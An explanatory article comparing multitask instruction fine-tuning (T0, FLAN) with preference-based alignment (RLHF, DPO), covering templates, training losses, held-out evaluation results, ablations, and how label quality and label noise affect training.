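# Multitask instruction fine-tuning and preference-based alignment compared

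## What are multitask instruction fine-tuning and preference-based alignment?

Multitask instruction fine-tuning and preference-based alignment are two ways of training a language model to do what people ask. Both start from a model that can already predict text. In multitask instruction fine-tuning, researchers take existing datasets of solved problems, such as sentences with their translations or film reviews labeled positive or negative. They rephrase each problem as an instruction in ordinary language and train the model to give the recorded answer. In preference-based alignment, people compare two or more of the model's own responses to a request and say which they prefer, so no recorded answer is needed. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

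### Why a base model does not do as it is told

A language model is a neural network that gives probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A user supplies some text, the prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. What accumulates in this way is the completion. The probability of a whole completion y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in view:

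p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Developers train the model on a large body of text, much of it web pages, until it predicts the next token well. This training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. A model with only this training is called a base model.

Nothing in that training specifically rewards following instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked a Google base model with 137 billion parameters to translate the sentence "The dog runs" into French. The model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments.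 When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. These are quite reasonable continuations, since a page with one writing exercise tends to have others.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate this behavior, so their examples don't show how common it was. Wei and colleagues' results give some idea, since their base model scored near zero on most tasks that required writing text when the prompts were worded as plain instructions. Fortune (2022) reported the behavior as a problem with OpenAI's only product at the time, paid access to GPT-3, where a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might return more phrases like the request.

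Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that better training text would not fix this, because a base model is trained to produce plausible text, and plausible text often contains deliberate errors. A good textbook, for example, includes wrong answers in order to explain the mistakes. A base model trained on such books may follow a question with a wrong answer and then a paragraph on why the answer is wrong, which is acceptable output by the standard of its training.

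Base models may still be able to do the tasks. GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Before instruction training became common, people got base models to do tasks by writing a request as a text whose natural next words were the answer, for instance by ending it with "true, false, or neither? answer:", or by putting several solved examples before the new problem. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) describes further training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. That is an interpretation, but the amounts of computation involved are consistent with it. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (processing speed multiplied by time), while the two stages of further training that Ouyang and colleagues report took 4.9 and 60.

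Base models and instruction-trained models differed more sharply in 2021 than they do now. Many developers have since added midtraining, a phase that *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) places between training on the general corpus and the final training. This phase often includes instruction data. *OctoThinker* (2025) used a mix of 89% web text, 10% questions with answers and 1% instruction data, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include some instruction data at this stage. Recent base models may also have trained on other models' output, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) could not rule out for the Llama and Mistral families. These newer base models may well answer questions before any further training, so an experiment that uses one as its untrained baseline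 will tend to understate what instruction training contributes.

### Two prompts, two kinds of teaching

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model produces a given target text for each prompt. How much the model can learn this way depends on whether a good target text exists.

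The first prompt is "Does this premise entail this hypothesis?", with two sentences attached. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. For example, "A bear is swimming in the sea" entails "An animal is in the water". Language researchers had been collecting such pairs for years as a test of understanding. Each record in their datasets holds two sentences and a label: entailment, contradiction, or neutral if neither applies. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh et al., 2021) uses templates, which are patterns with slots for the sentences, to turn these records into instructions. In one template, the question is whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is, and the label becomes the target text "yes", "no" or "maybe". For the swimming bear, the target is "yes", which is the ground-truth answer, the one the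 dataset records as correct.

Training then reduces a quantity called the loss, here −log p("yes" | x), where x is the whole prompt. If the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In the usual procedure, as Chan and colleagues describe it, the software counts only the loss on the target and ignores the loss on the instruction, so the model is trained to answer the question but not to write it.

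Training a model on one task this way produces a model for that task. Multitask fine-tuning uses dozens of datasets at once, in the hope that the model learns more generally to respond to an instruction by answering it. The standard test is therefore a held-out task, a kind of task that the researchers excluded entirely from training. Wei and colleagues, for example, tested a model on entailment after leaving all entailment data out of its training.

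The prompt "Write a short story about a bear at the beach" has no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues include a slightly longer version, in which the bear befriends a seal and then goes home, among the sample prompts they wrote to imitate those of OpenAI's customers. An existing story about a bear could serve as the target, but SFT would then raise the probability of that story's exact words. Because probabilities must sum to one, this would lower the total probability of other texts, some of them just as good.

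A reader with no ideal story in mind can still compare two attempts. Perhaps one completion describes the beach nicely but forgets the seal, while another is plainer but has the whole plot, and the reader picks the plainer one. A preference label records that choice as a prompt, a preferred completion and a rejected completion. Preference-based alignment is training on many thousands of these labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict such choices, and the language model is trained to produce completions that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model trains directly on the pairs. In both methods the signal is relative, so the preferred story may still be poor, and the label doesn't show what a really good one would look like.

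Preference-based alignment could also use the swimming bear prompt, by asking a reader whether "yes" or "no" is the better completion. The reader would choose "yes", which the dataset already gives as the answer, so the comparison would take a person's time without adding information. Comparisons are more useful when the completions contain explanations, since two responses can both reach "yes" while one is much clearer. They are also riskier than an answer key, because a reader can prefer a fluent wrong explanation. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines alignment as shaping a model's behaviour to match stated human goals, and adds that matching people's preferences does not establish that the model is truthful.

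### Demonstrations

A third option, between the answer key and the comparison, is to pay somebody to write the bear story. A demonstration is a full response that a person writes to show how a prompt should be answered, though nowadays another model often writes it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, and began by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts.

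Mathematically, this is the same SFT that was applied to the entailment question. But "Yes" is the correct answer about the swimming bear, whereas the labeler's story is one of countless acceptable answers, and SFT has no way to mark that difference. In the same experiment, the model began to get worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after a single pass through the training demonstrations. The team continued for 16 passes because people's ratings of the model's own writing kept improving. This suggests that predicting a labeler's exact words and writing something labelers like are at least partly separate skills.

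SFT on demonstrations is easy to confuse with SFT on task datasets because "instruction tuning" can refer to either. Wei and colleagues use the term for fine-tuning on datasets rephrased as instructions. Chan and colleagues use it for any training on pairs of instructions and responses, and their example, a chatty explanation of statistics for a child, has no fixed correct answer. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that instruction tuning is often combined with RLHF. A claim that instruction tuning makes models more or less truthful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of training the researchers used. Multitask instruction fine-tuning is the narrow kind, which uses existing task datasets with known answers.

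### Prompt source, label and objective

Three questions about any training run clear up much of the confusion: where the prompts came from, what people supplied for each prompt, and what quantity the training increased or decreased. Well-known systems combine particular answers, but each answer can vary independently. Webson and colleagues made T0, Wei and colleagues made FLAN, and Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3.

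| Training | Source of the prompts | What people supply | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, FLAN | Existing datasets, through templates | A ground-truth answer | Raise the probability of the answer |
| InstructGPT, first stage | Customers and labelers | A demonstration | Raise the probability of the demonstration |
| InstructGPT, final result (RLHF) | Customers and labelers | Rankings of the model's completions | Raise the score from a reward model |
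| DPO | Any source | A choice between two completions | Raise the preferred completion's probability relative to the rejected one's |

In InstructGPT, the prompts for demonstrations and for rankings came from the same two sources, so the label and the objective change between its first stage and its final result, but the source of the prompts stays mostly the same. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the opposite kind of comparison. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on the T0 data and the FLAN data, about a million examples each, and compared the results with the model trained on demonstrations. All three models had the same starting point and objective, so any difference between them must come from the data and the details of the runs, not from reinforcement learning or human comparisons.

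The training objective can also change while the type of label stays the same. Türkoğlu describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, using rules that checked whether its answers were correct. The labels are correct answers, as in T0, but the model writes its own steps to the answer and is rewarded for reaching it, instead of learning to copy a target text. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Chan and colleagues point out that some developers also use an existing model, instead of people, to judge which completion is better.

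The finished InstructGPT differs from T0 in all three ways. If people prefer InstructGPT, the cause may be the comparisons, but it may also be the prompts. Labelers classed 45.6% of customers' requests as text generation, like the bear story, and only 3.5% as classification, which includes the entailment question. A model trained on customers' prompts would have had an advantage with customers whatever its objective was.

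### Where the two methods came from

The two methods developed separately. Rich Caruana described multitask learning, which means training one model on several tasks together, in 1997, and Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston applied it to language in 2008. Different tasks have different kinds of output, so the approach needed a common format. Bryan McCann and colleagues recast ten language tasks as question answering in 2018, and Google's T5 model then treated every task as text in, text out, though its prompts were mostly just tags identifying the dataset. FLAN (September 2021) and T0 (October 2021) replaced these tags with instructions that a person could follow, and were tested on kinds of task absent from training. Learning from comparisons began in reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano and colleagues used human feedback in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games.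 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the technique to language models in 2019, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default on its paid service, and the paper that followed in March applied the technique to instructions of every sort and compared the resulting models with FLAN and T0. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023.

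## How did T0 and FLAN turn existing datasets into instructions?

People wrote the instructions by hand for each dataset rather than for each example. All the records in a dataset have the same fields, so about ten templates are enough to turn thousands of records into prompts with target texts. Wei and colleagues wrote the FLAN templates themselves, while Webson and colleagues collected theirs for T0 through an open call to other researchers.

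### From a record to an instruction

ANLI is a set of entailment problems that people wrote to be difficult for language models. In one record, the premise is a passage about the trolleybus system in Parma, Italy, and the hypothesis is "The trolleybus system has over 2 urban routes". The label is 0, which means entailment; 1 means neutral and 2 means contradiction.

A T0 template has an input part and a target part. One of the fifteen input templates for ANLI reads:

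> Suppose {premise} Can we infer that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe?

Software creates the instruction by copying the passage and the hypothesis into the slots. The target part uses a list of answer words, here "Yes", "Maybe", "No". The label gives the position in that list, counting from zero, so label 0 produces the target "Yes", label 1 "Maybe" and label 2 "No". The order of the list must match the dataset's numbering. In CommitmentBank, a smaller entailment dataset, label 1 means contradiction, so the list is "Yes", "No", "Maybe".

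Other templates turn the same label into different words. Label 0 becomes "Always" in a template whose options are always, sometimes and never, and "Guaranteed" in one whose options are guaranteed, possible and impossible. Because the answer words vary between templates, a model has to use the wording of the instruction to determine which answers are valid.

T0 was never trained on the Parma record because Webson and colleagues kept all entailment data for testing and used these templates only to pose the test questions. They prepared T0's training datasets in the same way. One of these, the Microsoft paraphrase corpus, contains pairs of news sentences labeled by whether the two mean the same thing. A typical template turns each pair into a question about whether they do, with "yes" or "no" as the target.

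Templates can also reverse a task. For the paraphrase corpus, one template gives only the first sentence and an instruction to paraphrase it, and the second sentence becomes the target. This works only if the sentences match, so the template skips every record labeled "no". Wei and colleagues similarly reversed film review classification. Most of their templates ask whether a review is positive, but some ask for a review with a given sentiment. They allowed up to three such reversed templates among the ten for each dataset. Reversing a task requires no new labels, and it gives the model practice at writing whole sentences from datasets whose recorded answers are single words.

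### The training loss

With targets of more than one token, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the whole target text y given the instruction x:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

If the target is one token, such as "yes", the loss has only the first term. If the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, they add about 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss, for a total of about 1.02. Most of that comes from the middle token, where the prediction has the most room to improve. Each term is conditioned on the earlier target tokens, so training teaches the model to continue the recorded answer, never its own output. The formula also treats the recorded answer as correct, even when the label is wrong.

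Training minimizes this loss over a mixture of datasets, so the result depends on how often each dataset comes up. Some datasets are a hundred times larger than others, so a few would dominate if examples were drawn purely at random. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and gave no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000. CommitmentBank, with 200 training examples, therefore came up a fifteenth as often as any dataset of 3,000 or more. Webson and colleagues set a much higher limit, treating any dataset of over 500,000 examples as if its size were 500,000 divided by its number of templates.

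### The two recipes

| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters, decoder-only | T5+LM, 11 billion parameters, encoder-decoder |
| Datasets | 62, in 12 clusters | 62, in 12 kinds of task; 39 for training |
| Templates | Ten per dataset, by the research team | About eight per training dataset, by outside contributors as well |
| Languages | Mostly English, with translation tasks | English only |
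| Models for the main tests | One for each cluster under test | One for all tests |

Both teams used 62 datasets in 12 groups, but this is a coincidence, since the lists differ. The base models differ more. A decoder-only model such as LaMDA-PT processes the prompt and completion as one sequence, while an encoder-decoder model such as T5 uses one part to read the whole prompt and another to write the completion. Google first trained T5 on about a trillion tokens to fill in missing passages in web text. T5+LM is the same model after another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text prediction, which is closer to answering a prompt.

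T0's templates come from the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3. When Webson and colleagues described it, P3 held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, from 36 contributors at 24 institutions in 8 countries. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should be able to understand the prompt. The organizers otherwise encouraged variety. In one prompt for a dataset of Quora questions, the writer poses as a site administrator and asks whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged.

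FLAN's fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each and took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. It used about 246 million tokens in total, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used to pretrain LaMDA-PT.

### Scoring by ranking the options

To score a translation, the tester lets the model write and compares the result with a reference. A question with fixed options is harder to score this way, because a model may write "It does" where the answer key has "Yes". Webson and colleagues avoided this problem with rank classification, which compares the probabilities of the options instead of having T0 write an answer. For the Parma record, the software computes the log-probability of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as completions and takes the highest as the model's answer.

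A model can do well on this measure even when it would have written something else entirely, because accuracy depends on which option it gives the highest probability. The measure also puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by another number below one. Webson and colleagues did not correct for this.

Wei and colleagues also point out that if there are many ways to say "yes", the model's probability for a positive answer is spread across them, and the exact word "yes" may get less probability than "no". For classification tasks, they therefore ended each prompt with a line containing the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, so FLAN could learn during training to put its probability on the listed words. Many T0 prompts do much the same less formally, by ending in "Yes, no, or maybe?".

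### Keeping tasks out of training

Both teams tested on held-out tasks, but they held them out differently. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each cluster of tasks they tested, leaving that cluster out of the training data. The model tested on entailment was trained on translation, for example, and vice versa, so "FLAN" is a family of models. Webson and colleagues trained one T0 and held out four kinds of task: entailment, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), choosing the best continuation of a text, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They picked entailment partly because most people can do it without any training. They also left out of training every dataset OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, to keep the comparison fair.

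Researchers have to judge how different a held-out task should be from the training tasks. Two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other, so Wei and colleagues dropped the paraphrase datasets from training whenever they tested entailment. Webson and colleagues kept them, arguing that entailment runs in only one direction. One of them checked two entailment datasets by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. They concede that some question-answering datasets may contain entailment or pronoun questions, and that checking all of them was impractical. FLAN's entailment test is therefore the stricter of the two.

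The web text used to pretrain the base models might also have contained the test questions. Webson and colleagues found 5.2% of the hypotheses in RTE, an older entailment dataset, in T5's pretraining text, and 9.1% of the examples in HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation. Nearly all the examples in ANLI's first two rounds overlapped with LaMDA-PT's pretraining text, but about 97% or more of the overlaps were in the passages alone, and seeing a passage in pretraining does not reveal whether a new hypothesis follows from it.

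### Results on unseen tasks

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets it also beat GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. These counts use the best template for each dataset, which Wei and colleagues chose by its accuracy on a development set of labeled examples from the supposedly unseen task. On CommitmentBank, the best template scored 83.9%, while the average over all ten was 64.1%. The average is a better guide to what somebody would get by writing a single sensible instruction.

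T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Three of the 11 are successive rounds of ANLI, so the count covers fewer distinct tests than it seems to. On the other hand, Webson and colleagues reported T0's median score over all the prompts for a dataset instead of choosing one, while GPT-3's developers reported the score from a single prompt.

The base models are a more direct comparison than GPT-3 because FLAN and T0 are fine-tuned versions of them. The figures below are percentages correct, given as means over templates for FLAN and medians over prompts for T0 and T5+LM.

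| Dataset | Chance | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | T5+LM | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 |

T0's gains look much larger than FLAN's, partly because the two teams tested their base models differently. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, which suit a model that only continues text. Webson and colleagues gave T5+LM the same instructions as T0, and it scored near chance. T0's 29-point gain on RTE therefore reflects both a better ability to judge entailment and the ability to respond to an instruction at all. FLAN's 5-point gain is closer to a measure of entailment ability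 alone. CommitmentBank has only 56 test examples, so a single answer moves the score by nearly two points.

Translation shows that much of the gain can come from recognizing the task. On French to English, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. With five solved examples in the prompt, it scored 34.7. FLAN, which was not trained on translation for this test, averaged 35.5 from an instruction alone. The instruction helped about as much as the five examples, and the base model could evidently translate already.

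FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction adds little when the task is to finish a sentence, since the base model was already trained to do that. Webson and colleagues tested this idea on HellaSwag and Winogrande, the two datasets where T0 fell short of GPT-3. Removing the instructions raised T0's score on HellaSwag from 33.7% to 57.9% but hardly changed its score on Winogrande. StoryCloze also fits the explanation poorly, because FLAN and T0 both improved on it a great deal even though choosing the ending of a story is very close to ordinary text prediction.

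FLAN also failed at some tasks that seem easier than entailment. It could not reliably return the second word of a sentence. When given a question and asked to answer it in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Both teams ran ablations, in which they changed one part of the training setup and retrained the model. To see whether more kinds of task helped, Wei and colleagues held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and questions about world knowledge, and trained on between one and seven of the other task clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Going from one dataset per cluster to four also helped, improving the average by almost 10%. The team added the clusters in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show which contributed most.

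Webson and colleagues compared T0 with two versions trained on more datasets, T0+ with 49 and T0++ with 55. They write that the median on all five held-out entailment tests rose at each step. But in their full table of results, T0+ is below T0 on three of the five, and on RTE it drops from 81.2% to 65.0%. T0++ is above both on all five. More datasets probably help, but adding one batch can lower scores.

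The teams disagree about whether more prompts per dataset help. Wei and colleagues tried one, four and ten templates and were surprised to find almost no difference, since they had written ten to keep the model from fitting itself to one phrasing. Webson and colleagues went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 and found a higher median score on 8 of 11 test datasets and less variation between prompts on 7. Adding the reversed templates, for an average of about eight, raised the median on 9. They suspect that adding prompts helped more in their case because their prompts varied more in length and style. Even so, the first prompt often produced most of the gain. On RTE, the median was 51.8% with no prompted training, 79.2% with one prompt per dataset and 81.2% with the full set.

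Training on instructions makes a model less sensitive to a prompt's exact wording. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten RTE prompts through OpenAI's paid service. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt OpenAI had used in its own evaluation and close to chance with the other nine. T0's median score over the same ten prompts was above 80%.

Wei and colleagues trained two more models on the same data to test whether the instructions mattered or only the training on many tasks. One received only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" and its French translation. The other received a tag naming the task and dataset instead of an instruction. The table gives the average score over four held-out task clusters.

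| Prompts in training | Prompts in testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| None | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |

The score of 37.3 is a slightly unfair measure of the model trained without prompts, because its training included no instructions but the test did. The last row doesn't have this problem and is still eight points below FLAN, so the instructions helped beyond giving the model practice at the tasks. It is less clear whether the model uses their meaning as a person would. Webson and colleagues cite work that questions this, and they take no position on why prompts help.

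### The disagreement about model size

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment on models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Fine-tuning helped the two largest on held-out tasks and hurt the other three. They tentatively suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

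T0 has 11 billion parameters, not many more than the models that got worse, and Webson and colleagues report gains even at 3 billion. They suggest the difference may come from T5's pretraining, which had it fill in missing passages. Earlier studies had found this much more effective than plain text prediction. They also suggest that it may come from T0's prompts, which were more varied than FLAN's. They left both explanations for others to test.

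The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored far above chance on StoryCloze (85.1%) and on COPA (74.9%), a two-option test of cause and effect. It was within about half a point of chance on all three rounds of ANLI, on Winogrande and on the word-meaning test. The full results include no untuned model of the same size, but the untuned 11-billion-parameter model was near chance on StoryCloze and COPA, so a smaller untuned model is unlikely to have done well.

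The choice of test prompts may also explain some of the disagreement. Fine-tuning can't do much harm to the score of a base model that is already at chance, but LaMDA-PT, with prompts that suited it, scored high enough to drop considerably. Neither team ran the other's comparison, so the results don't establish a minimum model size for the method, but they do show that fine-tuning on many tasks can worsen a model's performance on new ones.

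### The larger collections that followed

FLAN's performance was still rising at seven task clusters, which suggested that adding more tasks would help. NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes several later collections with more tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions has 5 million examples in 55 languages and, according to NLP News, 76 tasks. Volunteers assembled it from existing datasets and some simple artificial tasks. Each instruction defines the task and adds good and bad sample answers with explanations, so it is much longer than a typical P3 prompt.

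The next collections mostly merged earlier ones. Flan 2022 combines the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with new datasets for reasoning, dialogue and writing programs. OPT-IML Bench starts from the same three and adds its own selection, including datasets for dialogue and for answering questions from supplied documents. xP3, a separate extension of P3, added 19 multilingual datasets and 11 code datasets. Fine-tuning on multilingual tasks with English prompts improved performance more than fine-tuning on English data alone.

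Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) and Srinivasan Iyer and colleagues (2022) ran ablations on collections of this size. According to NLP News, large models continued to benefit from more tasks, extending Wei and colleagues' finding with seven clusters. Reversing inputs and outputs also helped. Training on a mixture of prompts with and without solved examples improved performance on both kinds. The share of each source needed careful tuning.

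Flan 2022 also changed the targets for nine reasoning datasets by adding the steps that lead to the answer. The loss function is unchanged, but most of its terms now come from these steps.

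## What must the ground-truth answers be like?

The SFT loss uses one target text for each prompt and ignores every other possible answer. To teach a task well this way, every input needs a target that can be written as text, is correct, and ideally is close to the only acceptable answer. Classification meets these requirements fairly well, while story writing meets almost none of them.

| Task | Exists for every input? | Fits into text? | Correct? | Close to the only answer? |
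|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Yes, though some inputs fit no label well | Yes, with words in place of label numbers | Mostly | Yes, if the prompt lists the options |
| Extractive question answering | Only if the passage contains it | Yes, by copying the words | Mostly | Nearly |
| Translation | Only where somebody has translated the text | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Summarisation | Only where somebody has summarised the text | Yes, if short | Often adds outside facts | No |
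| Story writing | Rarely | Only short stories | No clear meaning | No |

Annotators in a classification task pick from a fixed list, so even a lukewarm film review gets a label. In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of a supplied passage, so some questions may have no answer. SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia articles, at first contained only questions that the passage answered. A model trained only on these learns to copy something out every time, even when the answer is missing. The developers later added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to correct this. The story about the bear at the beach has no existing answer, so somebody would have to write one.

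Webson and colleagues adapted some tasks so that their answers could be written as text. Where a dataset gives an answer as a position in a passage, T0's target is the words at that position. The organizers removed prompts that required counting or numerical indexing, and left out programming languages and parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammar. T0 and FLAN both limited targets to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words of English. Most news summaries fit within that limit, but most short stories would be cut off, and the model would train on openings without endings.

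The last requirement comes from how the loss treats good alternatives. Suppose a sentence has k equally good translations and the dataset contains one of them, chosen at random. The model does best by giving each translation a probability of 1/k, for an average loss of log k. That loss is zero with one translation and about 6.9 with 1,000, even though the model has made no mistake in either case. Each update also pulls the model toward one translation at the expense of the other 999. These pulls partly cancel out over many examples, so SFT on translations still works, but the model learns less efficiently than it would from questions with one answer.

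Even a correct answer can be a poor training target, for instance if the model could have generated a better one or if the answer states a fact the model hasn't learned.

### Where the answers came from

Crowd workers, who are paid online per item, wrote or labeled much of the entailment and question-answering data in the T0 and FLAN collections. Other answers came from exams. DREAM, one of T0's training datasets, uses dialogues and multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese learners, and ARC, in the FLAN collection, uses questions from school science tests. Exam answer keys probably contain few errors, but they exist only for subjects that schools test.

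For many of the larger datasets, researchers took text from the web and used something already on the page as the label. For the IMDB film reviews, they converted the star rating into "positive" or "negative". For Sentiment140, a set of tweets in the FLAN collection, they used the emoticons, so a sarcastic tweet with a smiley gets the wrong label. In XSum, which both teams used, the opening sentence of a BBC article serves as the summary of the rest.

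Error rates are available for some of these datasets, though not for the T0 and FLAN mixtures as a whole. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had crowd workers review them. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with 2.9% for IMDB. Error rates can be much higher for summaries. Joshua Maynez and colleagues (2020) checked 500 XSum articles and found that about three quarters of the reference summaries contained information the article didn't support. XSum uses the opening sentence of a news story as the summary, and that sentence often gives facts that the rest of the story never repeats.

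### Nearly free, but only for some tasks

Reusing datasets saved work because other people had already produced the answers. Wei and colleagues reused existing datasets because building a large collection from scratch would have been "resource-intensive". They wrote only about 620 templates themselves.

But models could practice only what researchers had already labeled. Webson and colleagues narrowed the range further by excluding datasets that required specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. Asking people to invent new tasks does not fully solve the problem. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Self-Instruct* that people mostly come up with tasks that are already popular in language research. Such tasks leave out much of what OpenAI's customers wanted, since few of them wanted classification.

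### Learning the format and learning the task

A model can learn from a wrong answer. A wrong "no" still shows that the question calls for "yes" or "no" rather than a paragraph. Several experiments try to separate learning the format from learning the task.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions and altered the task definitions and worked examples in its prompts. In one version, they reduced each classification task's definition to a list of allowed labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. In another, they used worked examples with wrong answers. The training targets stayed correct throughout, so the experiments test only the effect of corrupting the instructions.

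The simplified definitions worked almost as well as the originals. The wrong examples also did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task, though correct examples did slightly better at 200. A single training item per task raised the share of classification answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. But picking a valid label at random would have scored 42.6%, so at that point the model had apparently learned little beyond which answers were allowed. At 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, which suggests some learning of the tasks.

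T0 had the reverse problem on the same test. Only 65% of its classification answers were in a valid format, and its accuracy was 34%, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels, its accuracy rose to 51%.

In *Learning Instructions with Unlabeled Data for Zero-Shot Cross-Task Generalization*, Gu, Ke and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 700-million-parameter T5 on T0's training tasks, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. Average accuracy on nine held-out classification datasets was 43.0% before fine-tuning, 44.8% with random labels and 56.9% with correct labels. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points gained depended on the labels being correct.

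Format seems far more important in Kung and Peng's results than in Gu and colleagues', but the two teams scored their models differently. Gu and colleagues used rank classification, which compares only the permitted options, while Kung and Peng scored the text the model wrote. Learning the format therefore raises Kung and Peng's scores a great deal but rank classification scores very little.

Gu and colleagues also tried roughly correct targets, which they produced from ordinary text with simple rules, such as labeling a review's sentiment from its keywords. Training on these without human labels raised the average to 49.6%, an increase nearly half as large as the one from human labels. When they randomized the rule-made labels and mixed those examples into the correct human-labeled data, the average fell from 56.9% to 52.3%.

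### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Random errors do less harm than their number suggests. Suppose a task has two labels and somebody flips a fraction e of them at random. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the average loss is

−(1 − e) log p − e log(1 − p)

Expected loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of p = 1 − e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. With 40% of the labels flipped, the ideal model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and still chooses it every time. At 50%, the labels carry no information about the correct answer. Real models do worse because they have limited data and can memorize individual wrong labels.

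*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests this on three tasks, fine-tuning a separate model for each. It corrupts the data by flipping sentiment labels, replacing answers to questions with answers to other questions, and replacing translations with unrelated sentences. The table gives results for the two newer of its three models, Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion). F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

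| Task and measure | Model | No wrong targets | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, F1 | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 |
| Question answering, F1 | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 |
| English to French, BLEU | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| English to French, BLEU | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 |

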